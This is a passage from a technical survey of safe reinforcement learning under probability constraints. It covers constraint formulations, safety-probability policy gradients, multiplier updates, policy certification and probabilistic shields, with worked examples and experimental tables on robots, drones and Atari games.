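Shen and colleagues prove that a coin-flip policy is also optimal under an expected-cost constraint. A stronger, older result, which Geibel and Wysotzki credit to Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), is that for a fixed starting state, one constraint and the same discount factor for reward and cost, some optimal policy needs no memory and flips a coin in at most one state. The damage example by Castellano and colleagues is the smallest case, since the agent has only one state in which to flip a coin. More constraints can require more randomness. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves that, in continuous time, an optimal policy under $k$ expected-cost constraints needs to mix at most $k+1$ deterministic policies.

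| Constraint | Memory | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode probability | Safety flag | One draw between two policies before the episode |
| Rolling probability, policies without memory | None | A coin flip between two actions, possibly in every state |
| Expected cost | None | A coin flip between two actions in at most one state |

Under a whole-episode probability constraint, the agent needs to remember whether it has already committed a violation, because the first one incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ and later ones incur none. Under an expected-cost constraint, the penalty for a violation doesn't depend on how many came before it, so the agent doesn't need to remember them.

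### When the agent gives up on safety

Schmid and colleagues use a simulated vehicle to show what an agent does once it has lost its flag. The vehicle moves at constant speed and incurs a cost at every step when it is far from a central point. They compared the exact solution, computed with their recursion, with a policy that is penalised for every unsafe step, as an expected-cost agent would be. Both were safe in 90% of runs. After straying into the unsafe area, the vehicle penalised per step left as quickly as it could. The vehicle using the exact solution kept driving through the area, because once it had lost its flag it was only minimising cost. Its average cost was 7,260, against 7,580 for the other vehicle, so part of its advantage came from behaviour that many designers would not want.

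In a second example, the agent manages a fishery and must keep the fish population at 13 units or more for all 100 time steps with probability 0.75. Below that level, the population almost never recovers. When the population is already in danger, the agent with the flag tries to catch whatever is left. It catches 130.13 units on average, compared with 121.69 for an agent penalized for every step below the limit.

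The agent penalized for each unsafe step also behaves badly. It protects the fish until close to the end, then deliberately crashes the population when only a few steps of penalties remain. Penalizing every violation encourages an agent to recover from an early one, but also to postpone violations. In another example by Schmid and colleagues, one policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first of three steps and staying unsafe, and another has a 20% chance of a violation at the last step only. Their expected penalties are $0.3\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$, so at equal running cost the agent chooses the second policy, even though it is twice as likely to violate safety.

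A threshold of 0.6 allows the agent to fail in 40% of episodes, so if failing is cheap, the agent can save money by failing on purpose, even when it has had no bad luck. The mixture that closes the duality gap allows this, because one of its two policies may be to fail from the start.

Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications, and in their 2024 paper on linear programming they describe the behaviour as "hedonistic". They consider the standard problem suitable for tasks that repeatedly restart from the same state after N steps and whose constraints no longer matter once the agent has broken them.

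If a violation destroys the robot, it cannot act carelessly afterwards, so only deliberate failure remains a concern. How much the agent gains by failing deliberately depends on the objective. A drone penalized for energy use reduces its total penalty by crashing at take-off, whereas a drone rewarded for each delivery loses reward by crashing. A rolling constraint helps to some extent, because the threshold applies again as soon as the agent returns to the safe set. But it does not restrict an agent outside the safe set, so an agent that earns more reward there has a reason to stay.

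### Removing the advantage of failure

Most of the same researchers proposed a remedy in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. They argue that the standard problem makes sense for reversible violations, such as a building reaching 26°C instead of 23°C in summer, but not for plane crashes, because an airline should not count the fuel saved by a crash towards its operating profit. Their objective therefore counts only the cost of safe runs.

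Their smallest example has a single step. The agent can do nothing, which costs 0 and always ends in a violation, or make an attempt, which costs 1 and ends safely half the time. The probability of staying safe must be at least $h = 0.25$. If the agent makes the attempt with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p$ and its probability of staying safe is $p/2$. The standard problem therefore has one solution, $p = 0.5$. The agent does nothing half the time and stays safe in exactly 25% of episodes, although it could stay safe in 50% by always making the attempt.

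The new problem gives each run $\tau$ a weight $w(\tau)$ between 0 and 1 and applies it to both the cost $C(\tau)$ and the constraint:

$$\min_{\pi,\,w}\; E_\pi\big[w(\tau)\,C(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\big[w(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau \text{ is safe}\}\big] \ge h .$$

An unsafe run can add to the cost but never helps meet the constraint, so its best weight is 0. In the example, an agent that always makes the attempt can give each safe run a weight of 0.5. Its weighted safety is then $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which meets the threshold, and its weighted cost is also 0.25.

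| Policy | Probability of staying safe | Standard objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt half the time | 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Attempt every time | 50% | 1 | 0.25 |

Giving up no longer brings any advantage, but it isn't a disadvantage either, so both policies are optimal. The designer therefore needs a second optimisation to select the safest of the lowest-cost policies. In larger tests, the researchers found no measurable ambiguity of this kind.

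If every safe run had a weight of 1 and every unsafe run a weight of 0, an agent in the middle of a high-cost run could remove that run's cost from the objective by crashing. A drone that met a strong headwind, for example, would do better to hit a wall than to use up its battery getting home. The adjustable weights prevent this because a high-cost run can have a weight of 0 even if it ends safely. In effect, the objective adds up the costs of the lowest-cost safe runs that together have probability $h$ and ignores the rest.

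The researchers compared the two objectives on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target within 15 steps without entering an obstacle, with $h = 0.6$. Not reaching the target counted as a failure. The cost depends on how fast the vehicle drives, and the table gives its average in four environments.

| Environment | All runs: standard / new | Safe runs: standard / new | Failed runs: standard / new |
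|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.84 / 12.53 | 16.38 / 16.23 | 0.96 / 6.85 |
| Simple with a slit | 9.46 / 11.39 | 16.23 / 14.31 | 0.68 / 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 8.47 / 10.16 | 13.30 / 12.63 | 0.72 / 6.83 |
| Balls | 5.85 / 5.93 | 9.21 / 7.04 | 0.73 / 4.10 |

Under the standard objective, failed runs had almost no cost because the vehicle mostly stayed near its starting point. When it did set off, it took a cautious route. In the environment with a slit, lowering the threshold only increased the number of runs in which the vehicle stayed near its start, without reducing the cost of successful runs, as one would expect from a mixture of two fixed policies. Under the new objective, the vehicle used its risk allowance on the way to the target, for example by driving through the slit instead of around the obstacle. The cost of successful runs fell by 1% to 24%.

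The new objective raises the average cost over all runs by 20% to 27% in three of the environments and by 1% in the fourth. A company that pays for the energy of failed deliveries as well as successful ones might reasonably prefer the standard objective. The new objective also does not limit the cost of runs outside the lowest-cost share $h$.

Computation also becomes harder. The weight of a run depends on its total cost, so the agent must track the cost so far as well as the flag. In the experiments, this turned a grid of 50 by 50 positions into one of 50 by 50 by 225, and each value of $\lambda$ took 80 to 110 seconds to solve. A reinforcement-learning version avoids the grid, but the agent receives its reward for safety only at the end of a successful run, which makes learning slow or unstable. The researchers had to train it in three stages, starting with a $\lambda$ high enough to make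 it reach the target reliably. Training took 91 to 132 minutes, and the learned policies were worse than those from dynamic programming in three of the four environments. In the environment with the slit, the vehicle never learned to use it.

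## How is a policy trained to meet the threshold?

Exact methods for finding the best policy do not work for a walking robot, whose policy is usually a neural network. Training instead adjusts the network's weights slightly and repeatedly, each time in the direction that seems to improve the policy. Expected cost suits this procedure because every time step provides a signal, while a probability constraint provides only one per episode, which is whether a violation occurred.

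### One signal per step or one per episode

Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights. The usual formula for the direction of improvement is the *policy gradient theorem*:

$$\nabla_\theta J_r = E\Big[\sum_t R_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $R_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode. The gradient of the logarithm, called the *score*, is the change in weights that makes the action just taken more likely. Each action therefore becomes more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

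For an expected-cost constraint, the algorithm replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda c$ and uses the same formula. Suppose a robot commits violations at steps 12 and 40. The algorithm penalizes actions before step 12 for both violations, actions between the two for only the second, and later actions for neither, so one episode gives a rough idea of which actions were at fault. Under a probability constraint, the whole episode counts as unsafe, and every action in it gets the same score.

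### The gradient of the safety probability

In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Chen, Subramanian and Paternain gave what they believe is the first explicit formula for how the safety probability changes with the policy's weights. Their derivation works through the episode one step at a time. A shorter derivation, which Mestres and colleagues use for a more general result, treats the episode as a whole. Let $G(\tau)$ be 1 if episode $\tau$ contains no violation and 0 otherwise.

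1. The probability of a safe episode is the average of $G$, or $\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$, where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of episode $\tau$ under the current policy.
2. Changing the weights changes how likely each episode is, but not whether it is safe. The gradient is therefore $\sum_\tau \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$.
3. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, which turns the sum back into an average over episodes.
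4. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the action terms depend on $\theta$.

The result is

$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{no violation}) = E\Big[\,G\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The gradient formula doesn't contain the transition probabilities, so the agent can estimate the gradient from experience alone. Mestres and colleagues point out that the formula follows from an identity Glynn published in 1990. The earlier lack of this formula is therefore at most part of the reason researchers settled on cumulative costs, and using the formula is harder than deriving it.

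In an unsafe episode $G$ is 0, so the episode contributes nothing to the estimate. If 1% of early episodes are safe, the other 99% contribute only to the reward gradient, so between one safe episode and the next, the policy moves towards higher reward with no correction for safety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In their test, an agent had to find its way around five obstacles. One policy took 40,000 episodes to train, and the slowest setting took 2,000,000.

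### Adding a safety critic

In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues replace the final outcome with a forecast. The episode is safe if it is safe up to step $t$ and also safe afterwards. At step $t$ the agent already knows about the first part, and a *safety critic* can estimate the probability of the second. Let $B_t$ be the safety flag at step $t$, which is 1 until the first violation, and let $S(s_t,a_t)$ be the probability of staying safe from step $t+1$ to the end. Averaging $G$ over everything that might happen after action $a_t$ gives $B_t\,S(s_t,a_t)$, so

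$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{no violation}) = E\Big[\sum_t B_t\,S(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

An episode with its first violation at step 15 now contributes a term for each earlier action. Actions after the violation, when the agent has lost its safety flag, still contribute nothing.

The delivery robot example shows how much the choice of estimate matters. Suppose a single weight $\theta$ controls the robot's probability of taking the shortcut, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and that $p$ is 0.5. The score is then +0.5 for the shortcut and −0.5 for the detour, and the true gradient of the safety probability is −0.025. The table gives the estimate from each kind of episode and the number of episodes needed to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

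| Score multiplied by | Slip (5% of episodes) | Safe shortcut (45%) | Detour (50%) | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome $G$ | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 379 |
| Exact critic | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.5 | 361 |
| $G$ minus 0.95 | −0.475 | +0.025 | −0.025 | 18 |
| Exact critic minus 0.95 | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 | 1 |

With the first formula, the robot learns nothing from a slip, and every safe trip along the shortcut makes the shortcut more likely. It learns to avoid the shortcut only because detours raise the probability of taking the detour slightly more. The last two rows subtract a *baseline*, here the average safety of 95%, so that a slip makes the shortcut less likely. The average estimate stays the same because the score averages to zero over the actions the policy might take. Mestres and colleagues include baselines in their formula. A baseline helps less early in training. If 1%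 of episodes are safe, the baseline is 0.01 and an unsafe episode has a weight of only −0.01, so most of the information still comes from the rare safe episodes.

The critic alone helps little here because the robot makes only one decision. It should help more in long episodes, but it has to be accurate, since any error in it biases the gradient. For their navigation task, Chen and colleagues used a very simple critic that computes the probability of staying safe from the distance to the nearest obstacle, using a smooth curve with two learned parameters. They fit the curve by comparing its predictions with what happened after each step, so unsafe episodes provide training data too. The distance presumably has to be measured after the action. Otherwise the critic would give every action in a given state the same value, and its contribution would average to zero, like a baseline's.

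Chen and colleagues also prove that the sum of the forecasts, $\sum_t B_t S(s_t,a_t)$, has lower variance than the sum of the outcomes, $\sum_t G$. The theorem leaves out the score, which multiplies every term in the real gradient, and they describe the corresponding claim about the gradient itself as "merely an intuition".

The intuition is right for any single step, but it can fail for the sum. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and is safe only if it picks one of each. The same weight sets the probability of left both times, and that probability is currently 50%. The true gradient is zero. The first formula gives exactly zero in every episode, because the two scores cancel whenever the episode is safe. The critic version gives +0.25 or −0.25 at random. Such exact cancellation is probably rare, and in the navigation task the critic version converged faster and varied less between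 runs.

### Adjusting the multiplier

Either gradient provides the missing step in the primal-dual loop for a probability constraint. Chen and colleagues' version, Safe Primal-Dual, updates the policy along the gradient of the return plus $\lambda$ times the gradient of the safety probability, estimating both from a single episode. It then runs an episode with the new policy and sets the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda - \eta\,(G - h)\big)$, where $G$ is the outcome of that episode.

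They used $h = 0.95$ and $\eta = 0.002$. With these values, a safe episode lowers $\lambda$ by 0.0001 and an unsafe one raises it by 0.0019, so $\lambda$ stops drifting when there are 19 safe episodes for every unsafe one.

In the navigation task, $\lambda$ settled at about 20 with the first gradient and about 10 with the critic. The two runs solve the same problem, so exact methods should give the same $\lambda$. The values may differ because the learned critic overstates how strongly actions affect safety, in which case a smaller $\lambda$ has the same effect.

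The guarantees apply to an idealised version of the algorithm that, between updates of $\lambda$, improves the policy until its score for the current $\lambda$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the policies produced during training have an average safety probability of at least $h$ and an average return of at least $P^\star - \epsilon - \eta h^2/2$, where $P^\star$ is the best return under the probability constraint. The term $\eta h^2/2$ is only 0.0009 with the values above, so nearly all the possible loss comes from $\epsilon$. But $\epsilon$ may be large for a neural network, because gradient steps can get stuck far from the best policy.

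Neither guarantee applies to any one policy. If the delivery robot's algorithm keeps switching between the shortcut and the detour, its policies can be 95% safe on average, but a designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment has an even chance of deploying the one that breaks the constraint. Saving all the policies and drawing one at random before each episode fixes this, but people usually keep the last policy. The practical algorithm also takes only one policy step per update of $\lambda$, which the theorems do not cover.

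### Rewarding runs of safe steps

Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look for a compromise between the signal at every step and the single signal per episode. They consider every window of $w$ consecutive steps and count the windows that contain no violation. An episode with steps 0 to $T$ has $T+2-w$ windows, and the constraint is

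$$E[\text{number of safe windows}] \;\ge\; (T+2-w) - \delta .$$

With $w = 1$, the formula is the expected-cost stand-in with a budget of $\delta$. With $w = T+1$, the only window is the whole episode, and the formula becomes the probability constraint. For any $w$ in between, the union bound over windows shows that a policy that meets the constraint has a violation probability of at most $\delta$. Chen and Paternain describe the choice of $w$ as a trade between bias and variance, because longer windows bring the problem closer to the intended one but make the estimates noisier.

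However, the bias does not always shrink as $w$ grows. In the middle of a long episode, a one-step violation falls in one window of length 1 but in six windows of length 6. The constraint therefore becomes six times as strict at $w = 6$, in a case where the ordinary stand-in was exact. A larger $w$ does bring the relative weights of short and long violations closer to those in the probability constraint, which counts them equally. A ten-step violation counts ten times as much as a one-step violation at $w = 1$, two and a half times as much at $w = 6$, and the same at $w = T+1$.

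The training algorithm keeps this improvement without the extra strictness. It gives the agent a bonus of $\lambda$ at each step if the last $w$ steps were all safe, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning method can train the policy. But it adjusts $\lambda$ using the share of episodes that were safe from start to finish, rather than the number of safe windows. The window length affects only how the bonus ranks different accidents.

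Chen and Paternain tested windows of six steps on two simulated robots, a ball and a car, with three tasks each. Episodes had a horizon of 200 steps and the target was 95%. Each cell gives the return and the share of safe episodes at the end of training.

| Task | One-step windows (expected cost) | Six-step windows | Whole episode (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 373.8, 60% | 379.9, 87% | 3.1, 61% |
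| Ball, circle | 103.3, 63% | 142.9, 84% | 18.1, 81% |
| Ball, reach | 0.93, 66% | 1.48, 80% | −0.66, 76% |
| Car, run | 240.7, 56% | 230.3, 88% | 71.2, 87% |
| Car, circle | 54.9, 75% | 63.7, 82% | 26.9, 96% |
| Car, reach | 1.18, 89% | 1.69, 88% | 0.01, 97% |

Six-step windows gave a higher return than one-step windows in five of the six tasks and higher safety in five. Training on the whole-episode outcome reached the 95% target in two tasks but lost most of the return in every task, and in two of the ball tasks the agent learned almost nothing useful. Six-step windows are a better compromise than either extreme, but they never reached the target, so a designer who needs 95% would have to train for longer or set a higher target.

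### Shortening the future after a violation

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, get a signal from every step by changing the discount factor. They give each step a survival factor $\sigma(s,a)$, which is 1 if there is no violation and lower if there is one. The value of an action is then

$$Q(s,a) = \sigma(s,a)\,\Big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,E\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

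A violation reduces the reward for the current step and every later step, as if the agent had survived the current step only with probability $\sigma$. The equation relates $Q$ at one step to $Q$ at the next, so standard algorithms can learn $Q$ from single steps without waiting for the episode to end.

The constraint requires the agent to survive until a random end time with probability at least $h$, where the chance of ending after each step is $1-\gamma$. The multiplier adds a constant $\lambda$ to the reward at every step. The agent collects this bonus only while it survives, so the total bonus is proportional to the survival probability. In an ordinary problem of this kind, every policy would collect the same bonus, so it would not affect which policy is best. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$ and any violation sets $\sigma$ to 0. A violation then loses the agent about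 100 units of future reward without the bonus, or about 500 with $\lambda = 4$.

When every violation sets $\sigma$ to 0, surviving means having no violation, so the constraint limits the probability of a violation during a mission of random length. If violations leave $\sigma$ above 0, a policy can have violations and still survive, so the constraint no longer limits that probability directly. For example, if each violation sets $\sigma$ to 0.9, policy A survives with probability at least 90% even though it has one violation in every episode. Milosevic and colleagues use a factor that stays above 0, $\sigma = e^{-kc}$, where $c$ measures how bad the violation is and $k$ sets the severity of the penalty. They also show that the survival probability can stay the same while the expected total cost grows without limit, so their method cannot replace an expected-cost constraint in general.

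The main test was a simulated human body with 90 muscles that had to walk within limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of its feet on the ground. One of the two algorithms matched the realism of a specialised method for natural walking, and reached its best result after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for that method. The reward was 1 minus effort, so every step already included a bonus for survival, and training used no multiplier. The result shows that the signal is easy to learn from, but it does not test whether training can meet a chosen threshold.

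### Keeping every update near the limit

The primal-dual guarantee is an average over many policies, some of which may be dangerous. That matters if the robot trains in the real world, or if training may stop at any time. Mestres and colleagues aim to keep every policy close to the limit. Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, first lets an ordinary method propose an update and then checks it. (They use PPO, or proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy-gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy.)

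Let $v$ be the amount by which the current policy exceeds its safety limit, so that $v$ is negative for a policy within the limit. Let $g$ be the gradient of $v$. The algorithm chooses the direction $\xi$ closest to the proposal that satisfies

$$\alpha v + g^{\top}\xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\xi\|^2 \le 0 .$$

The middle term is the predicted change in $v$ per unit of step size. If the policy is under the limit, one update is allowed to use only a fraction of the remaining margin, and the fraction depends on $\alpha$. If the policy is over the limit, the update has to reduce $v$. The last term discourages large updates, for which the prediction is unreliable. The algorithm applies a proposed update unchanged if it passes the test. If no direction passes, the algorithm ignores reward and only reduces the cost, as CPO does in that case.

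With a constant step size $\eta$, Mestres and colleagues prove that with high probability every policy during training satisfies

$$v_t \;\le\; (1-\alpha\eta)^t\,v_0 + \big(1-(1-\alpha\eta)^t\big)\,\bar c ,$$

where $v_0$ belongs to the initial policy and $\bar c$ depends on the errors in the estimates. If training starts from a safe policy, no later policy exceeds the limit by more than $\bar c$. For a probability constraint with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\bar c = 0.02$, for example, no policy would have a violation probability above 12%. If the initial policy is unsafe, its excess shrinks by a constant factor with each update. More episodes reduce the sampling error in $\bar c$ but not the bias, and the probability that the bound fails grows in proportion to the number of updates.

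The bound describes the experiments poorly. The number of episodes it requires per update grows slightly faster than the number of weights in the network. The hidden layers alone of one humanoid policy have about 164,000 weights. If the entries of the estimated gradient are at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure per update would require nearly 600 million episodes per update. The robots trained on 4,096 parallel simulations of 24 steps each. In the same experiment, $\alpha\eta$ was 0.00001 and there were about 6,000 updates, so the theorem allows 94% of an unsafe policy's initial excess to remain at the end of training. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

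The robots trained on the cumulative stand-in mentioned earlier rather than the yes-or-no signal, which tended to stall learning. An unsafe step receives a penalty of almost 1. A safe step earns a credit of up to $\delta/(T+1)$, which shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set or slightly beyond it. For an episode of 500 steps with $\delta = 0.1$, the largest credit is 0.0002. Though small, the credit rewards the robot for keeping its distance from the edge even in episodes without a violation, which a yes-or-no signal cannot do.

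They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl with $\delta = 0.1$. When walking, for example, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground, limit how far it leaned and stay balanced over its feet. They also trained a small Crazyflie drone to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it, with $\delta = 0.05$. In every task, a smaller share of episodes contained a violation than with plain PPO, although the drone's PPO already included safety penalties. In the walking and drone tasks, rewards were comparable to PPO's. In the squatting task, RSGF-RL was safer than both CPO and PPO with a learned multiplier. It earned more reward than CPO and about the same as PPO with the multiplier.

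PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well on squatting, so the main advantage of RSGF-RL is that the designer does not have to search for the penalty, though they still have to choose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the step size. The policies trained in simulation worked on the real robots without further training. These results are good evidence that the update rule is practical, but little evidence of how well an algorithm can train on the safety probability itself.

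### Certifying the policy before use

Lu and Yi ask how much data it takes to be confident that a learned policy meets its threshold. Testing policies one at a time is wasteful, because episodes run with one policy do not directly certify another, and the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Their *Bellman distributional certificate* uses the same data for all of them:

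1. Sample each action in each state $n$ times and record where it leads.
2. For each state and action, collect all the transition probabilities that are statistically compatible with the samples.
3. Calculate the violation probability backwards from the end of the episode, as in the earlier recursion, but assume the most dangerous compatible transition probabilities at every step.
4. Among the policies whose calculated violation probability is at most $\delta$, choose the one with the highest estimated return. If there are none, report the problem as unresolved.

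The certificate is very conservative when data are scarce. The robot on the raised platform falls from the edge with probability 20%. If it falls in 20 of 100 samples, the formula (with a 5% overall chance of error) requires the certificate to assume a probability of about 39%. With 2,000 falls in 10,000 samples, the assumed probability is about 22%.

As long as the true transition probabilities are among the compatible ones, the calculated risk is never below the true risk for any policy, including one chosen after looking at the data. Such guarantees normally fail for a policy chosen that way. With high probability, the selected policy meets the original constraint, and its return is close to that of the best policy that meets the constraint with a small safety margin. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can succeed with much less data in the worst case. Halving the safety margin quadruples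 the part of the data requirement that comes from safety. The part that comes from estimating the return is the same as in a problem without constraints.

Lu and Yi make strong assumptions. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, each action can lead to only a few next states, and the learner must be able to try any action in any state, which usually requires a simulator. They also assume a solver for step 4, but do not claim that it runs quickly.

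One test of the method used a simulated electricity grid with a battery, where the probability of a serious overload had to stay below 15%. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the method found a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy every time. An expected-cost method, with a budget low enough to guarantee the same 15% limit, found no policy with up to 10,000 samples. With a million samples it did find one, but the return was about 0.2% lower than the first method's.

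For neural-network policies, Lu and Yi offer a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm trains a candidate with a policy-gradient method, then tests it on episodes not used in training. With $\delta = 5\%$, a margin of two percentage points and 95% confidence, the test requires about 18,400 episodes and accepts the policy if at most 4% of them contain a violation. Otherwise the algorithm returns no policy. Training is not guaranteed to produce a candidate that passes, but the test does not depend on how the candidate was trained, so it would work equally well after Safe Primal-Dual or RSGF-RL.

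## How is the N-step risk predicted and enforced while the agent acts?

A trained policy can still propose a dangerous action, perhaps because its safety guarantee held only on average or because the agent has reached a state it rarely saw in training. Before the agent acts, a shield replaces any proposed action after which the predicted probability of staying safe for the next N steps is below $h$. The shield can work with a policy from any training method, both during training and afterwards.

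Predicting the risk requires an assumption about what the agent does after the proposed action. Some shields calculate the risk as if the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on, so they block an action only if the risk would still be too high. Such a shield lets a car approach a junction at full speed as long as it can still brake in time. Others calculate the risk as if the agent will keep following its current policy, so they intervene earlier if that policy tends to brake too late.

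### Exact calculation with a risk budget

When the designer knows the transition probabilities, the backward recursion described earlier gives the highest achievable probability of staying safe from every state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses a version without a fixed horizon. For each state, it calculates the smallest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It deliberately overestimates this probability slightly, because an underestimate would break the paper's safety guarantee.

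Their shield adds a risk budget to the state, which is the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. The budget starts at $\delta$. Along with each action, the agent assigns a budget to every state that might come next, subject to two rules:

1. The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, must not exceed the current budget.
2. No state may receive a budget below the smallest risk achievable from it, so an unsafe state needs a budget of 1.

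Suppose the delivery robot starts with a budget of 0.05, and the slip can happen only partway along the shortcut. Once the robot is on the shortcut, its risk is 10%, so that state needs a budget of 0.10. The detour needs none. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose its route, the average budget needed is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$. The shield allows this, and the robot earns the full 8.0. Taking the shortcut every time would need a budget of 0.10, so the shield blocks it.

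Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy trained under these rules keeps the probability of a violation over the whole episode at or below $\delta$, both during and after training. The budget never rises on average, and reaching an unsafe state requires a budget of 1, so the probability of reaching one cannot exceed the initial budget. They also prove that the shield does not reduce the achievable reward if it uses exact values for the smallest achievable risks, because any policy that satisfies the whole-episode constraint can follow the rules by giving each next state its true risk as a budget.

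This method requires the designer to know every transition probability that affects safety. In a Pacman game with one ghost, coins do not affect safety, so the researchers left them out of the calculation, which still covered more than 100,000 states. The limit was a 1% chance of meeting the ghost in 1,000 steps. Shielded agents trained with PPO stayed within the limit throughout training, both in this game and in several simpler tasks. CPO and PPO with a learned multiplier seemed to learn the constraint, but neither reliably learned to earn reward at the same time.

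In one of the simpler tasks, the agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid containing lava, and each move had a 4% chance of going in a random other direction. The direct route was too risky for a 1% limit. The shielded agent found the safe way round and earned nearly the maximum reward, but it took much longer to learn than plain PPO, which took the direct route.

### Learning the probabilities while acting

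*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is. The algorithm counts transitions as the agent explores and, by default, recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. Most versions store a range for each probability instead of a single estimate. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one assumes 10% and allows it.

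Let $S^*_N(s,a)$ be the highest achievable probability of staying safe for N steps after action $a$ in state $s$. The shield allows the actions

$$\{a : S^*_N(s,a) \ge h\},$$

and if there are none, it allows every action whose safety is within a small tolerance of the best available. The default settings are $h = 0.95$, $N = 100$ and a tolerance of 0.01.

The guarantee is much weaker than when the probabilities are known. One of the three estimation methods produces ranges that contain all the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence, but the method that Brorholt and colleagues use by default does not. Even correct ranges would not limit the risk of a whole episode, because the shield ignores risks the agent has already taken. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, episodes last 20 steps, so the shield looks ahead to the end of every episode, but the final policy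 still committed a violation in 8.3% of episodes. The shield mostly had to use its fallback rule in this task.

During training, the agent ignores the shield and takes a random action 5% of the time. A cautious shield blocks actions it has little data on, so without these random actions the agent might never discover that some of the blocked ones are safe.

Brorholt and colleagues also varied the look-ahead, with 100 training runs per setting. Each cell gives the final policy's average reward and the share of its episodes with a violation.

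| Look-ahead N | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57, 40.1% | 24.61, 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57, 40.1% | 22.16, 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57, 40.1% | 13.55, 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12, 0% | 8.27, 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12, 0% | 1.24, 1.5% |

At the crossroads, the agent picks one of two roads and then follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but can lead to a violation. The shield blocked the dangerous road only when it looked ahead at least 100 steps. If the danger were the same at every step, a 40% risk over 100 steps would mean about 32% over 75 steps, which the shield would also have blocked. Most of the violations therefore probably come near the end of the road, long after the agent could have chosen the other road.

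In the gravity task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that it must not fall into. With a shield that used the true probabilities and the same 100-step look-ahead, the agent earned a reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. With the learned shield, it was about as safe but earned only 8.27, so most of that difference comes from not having the true probabilities.

### Simulating possible futures

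A typical Atari game has too many states to list, so Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the risk by simulation. They train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how the game will continue. Before each step, the shield uses this model to simulate many futures that start with the proposed action and then follow the current policy. It accepts the action if the share of safe futures is at least $h$ plus an error margin $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to minimise safety cost chooses the action.

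If the model were perfect, the number of futures $m$ would follow from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent samples can stray from its true value. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true safety with probability at least $1-f$ if

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{f}.$$

The shield can tell an action that is 95% safe from one that is 90% safe by setting its threshold at 92.5% and keeping the estimation error below 2.5 percentage points. With 95% confidence, this takes $\ln(40)/(2 \times 0.025^2)$, or about 2,950 futures. About 300 are enough for this comparison, because the formula also covers probabilities near 50%, where outcomes vary most. A shield that accepts an action when at most 21 of 300 futures contain a violation will misjudge either action about 5% of the time.

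Telling 95% from 94% takes about 74,000 futures by the same formula, because halving the margin quadruples the number. Higher confidence requires a much smaller increase. For a 95% chance that all 1,000 estimates in a 1,000-step episode are accurate enough, the union bound requires $f = 0.00005$, which raises the number of futures from 2,950 to about 8,500.

Goodall and Belardinelli required 90% safety and used 512 futures with a margin of 0.09. The pass mark was therefore 99%, so the shield overrode any action with more than five unsafe futures. An action with a true safety of 98% would pass only about 6% of the time, so the 90% requirement was in practice closer to 99%. Their earlier *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) discusses subtracting the margin from $h$ instead. That shield would rarely block an action that is safe enough, but it would let through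 some that are not.

The experiments used five Atari games with safety rules such as not crashing the car or not running out of oxygen. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. The table lists the total violations during training for the same learning algorithm with the shield, on its own, and with a learned multiplier.

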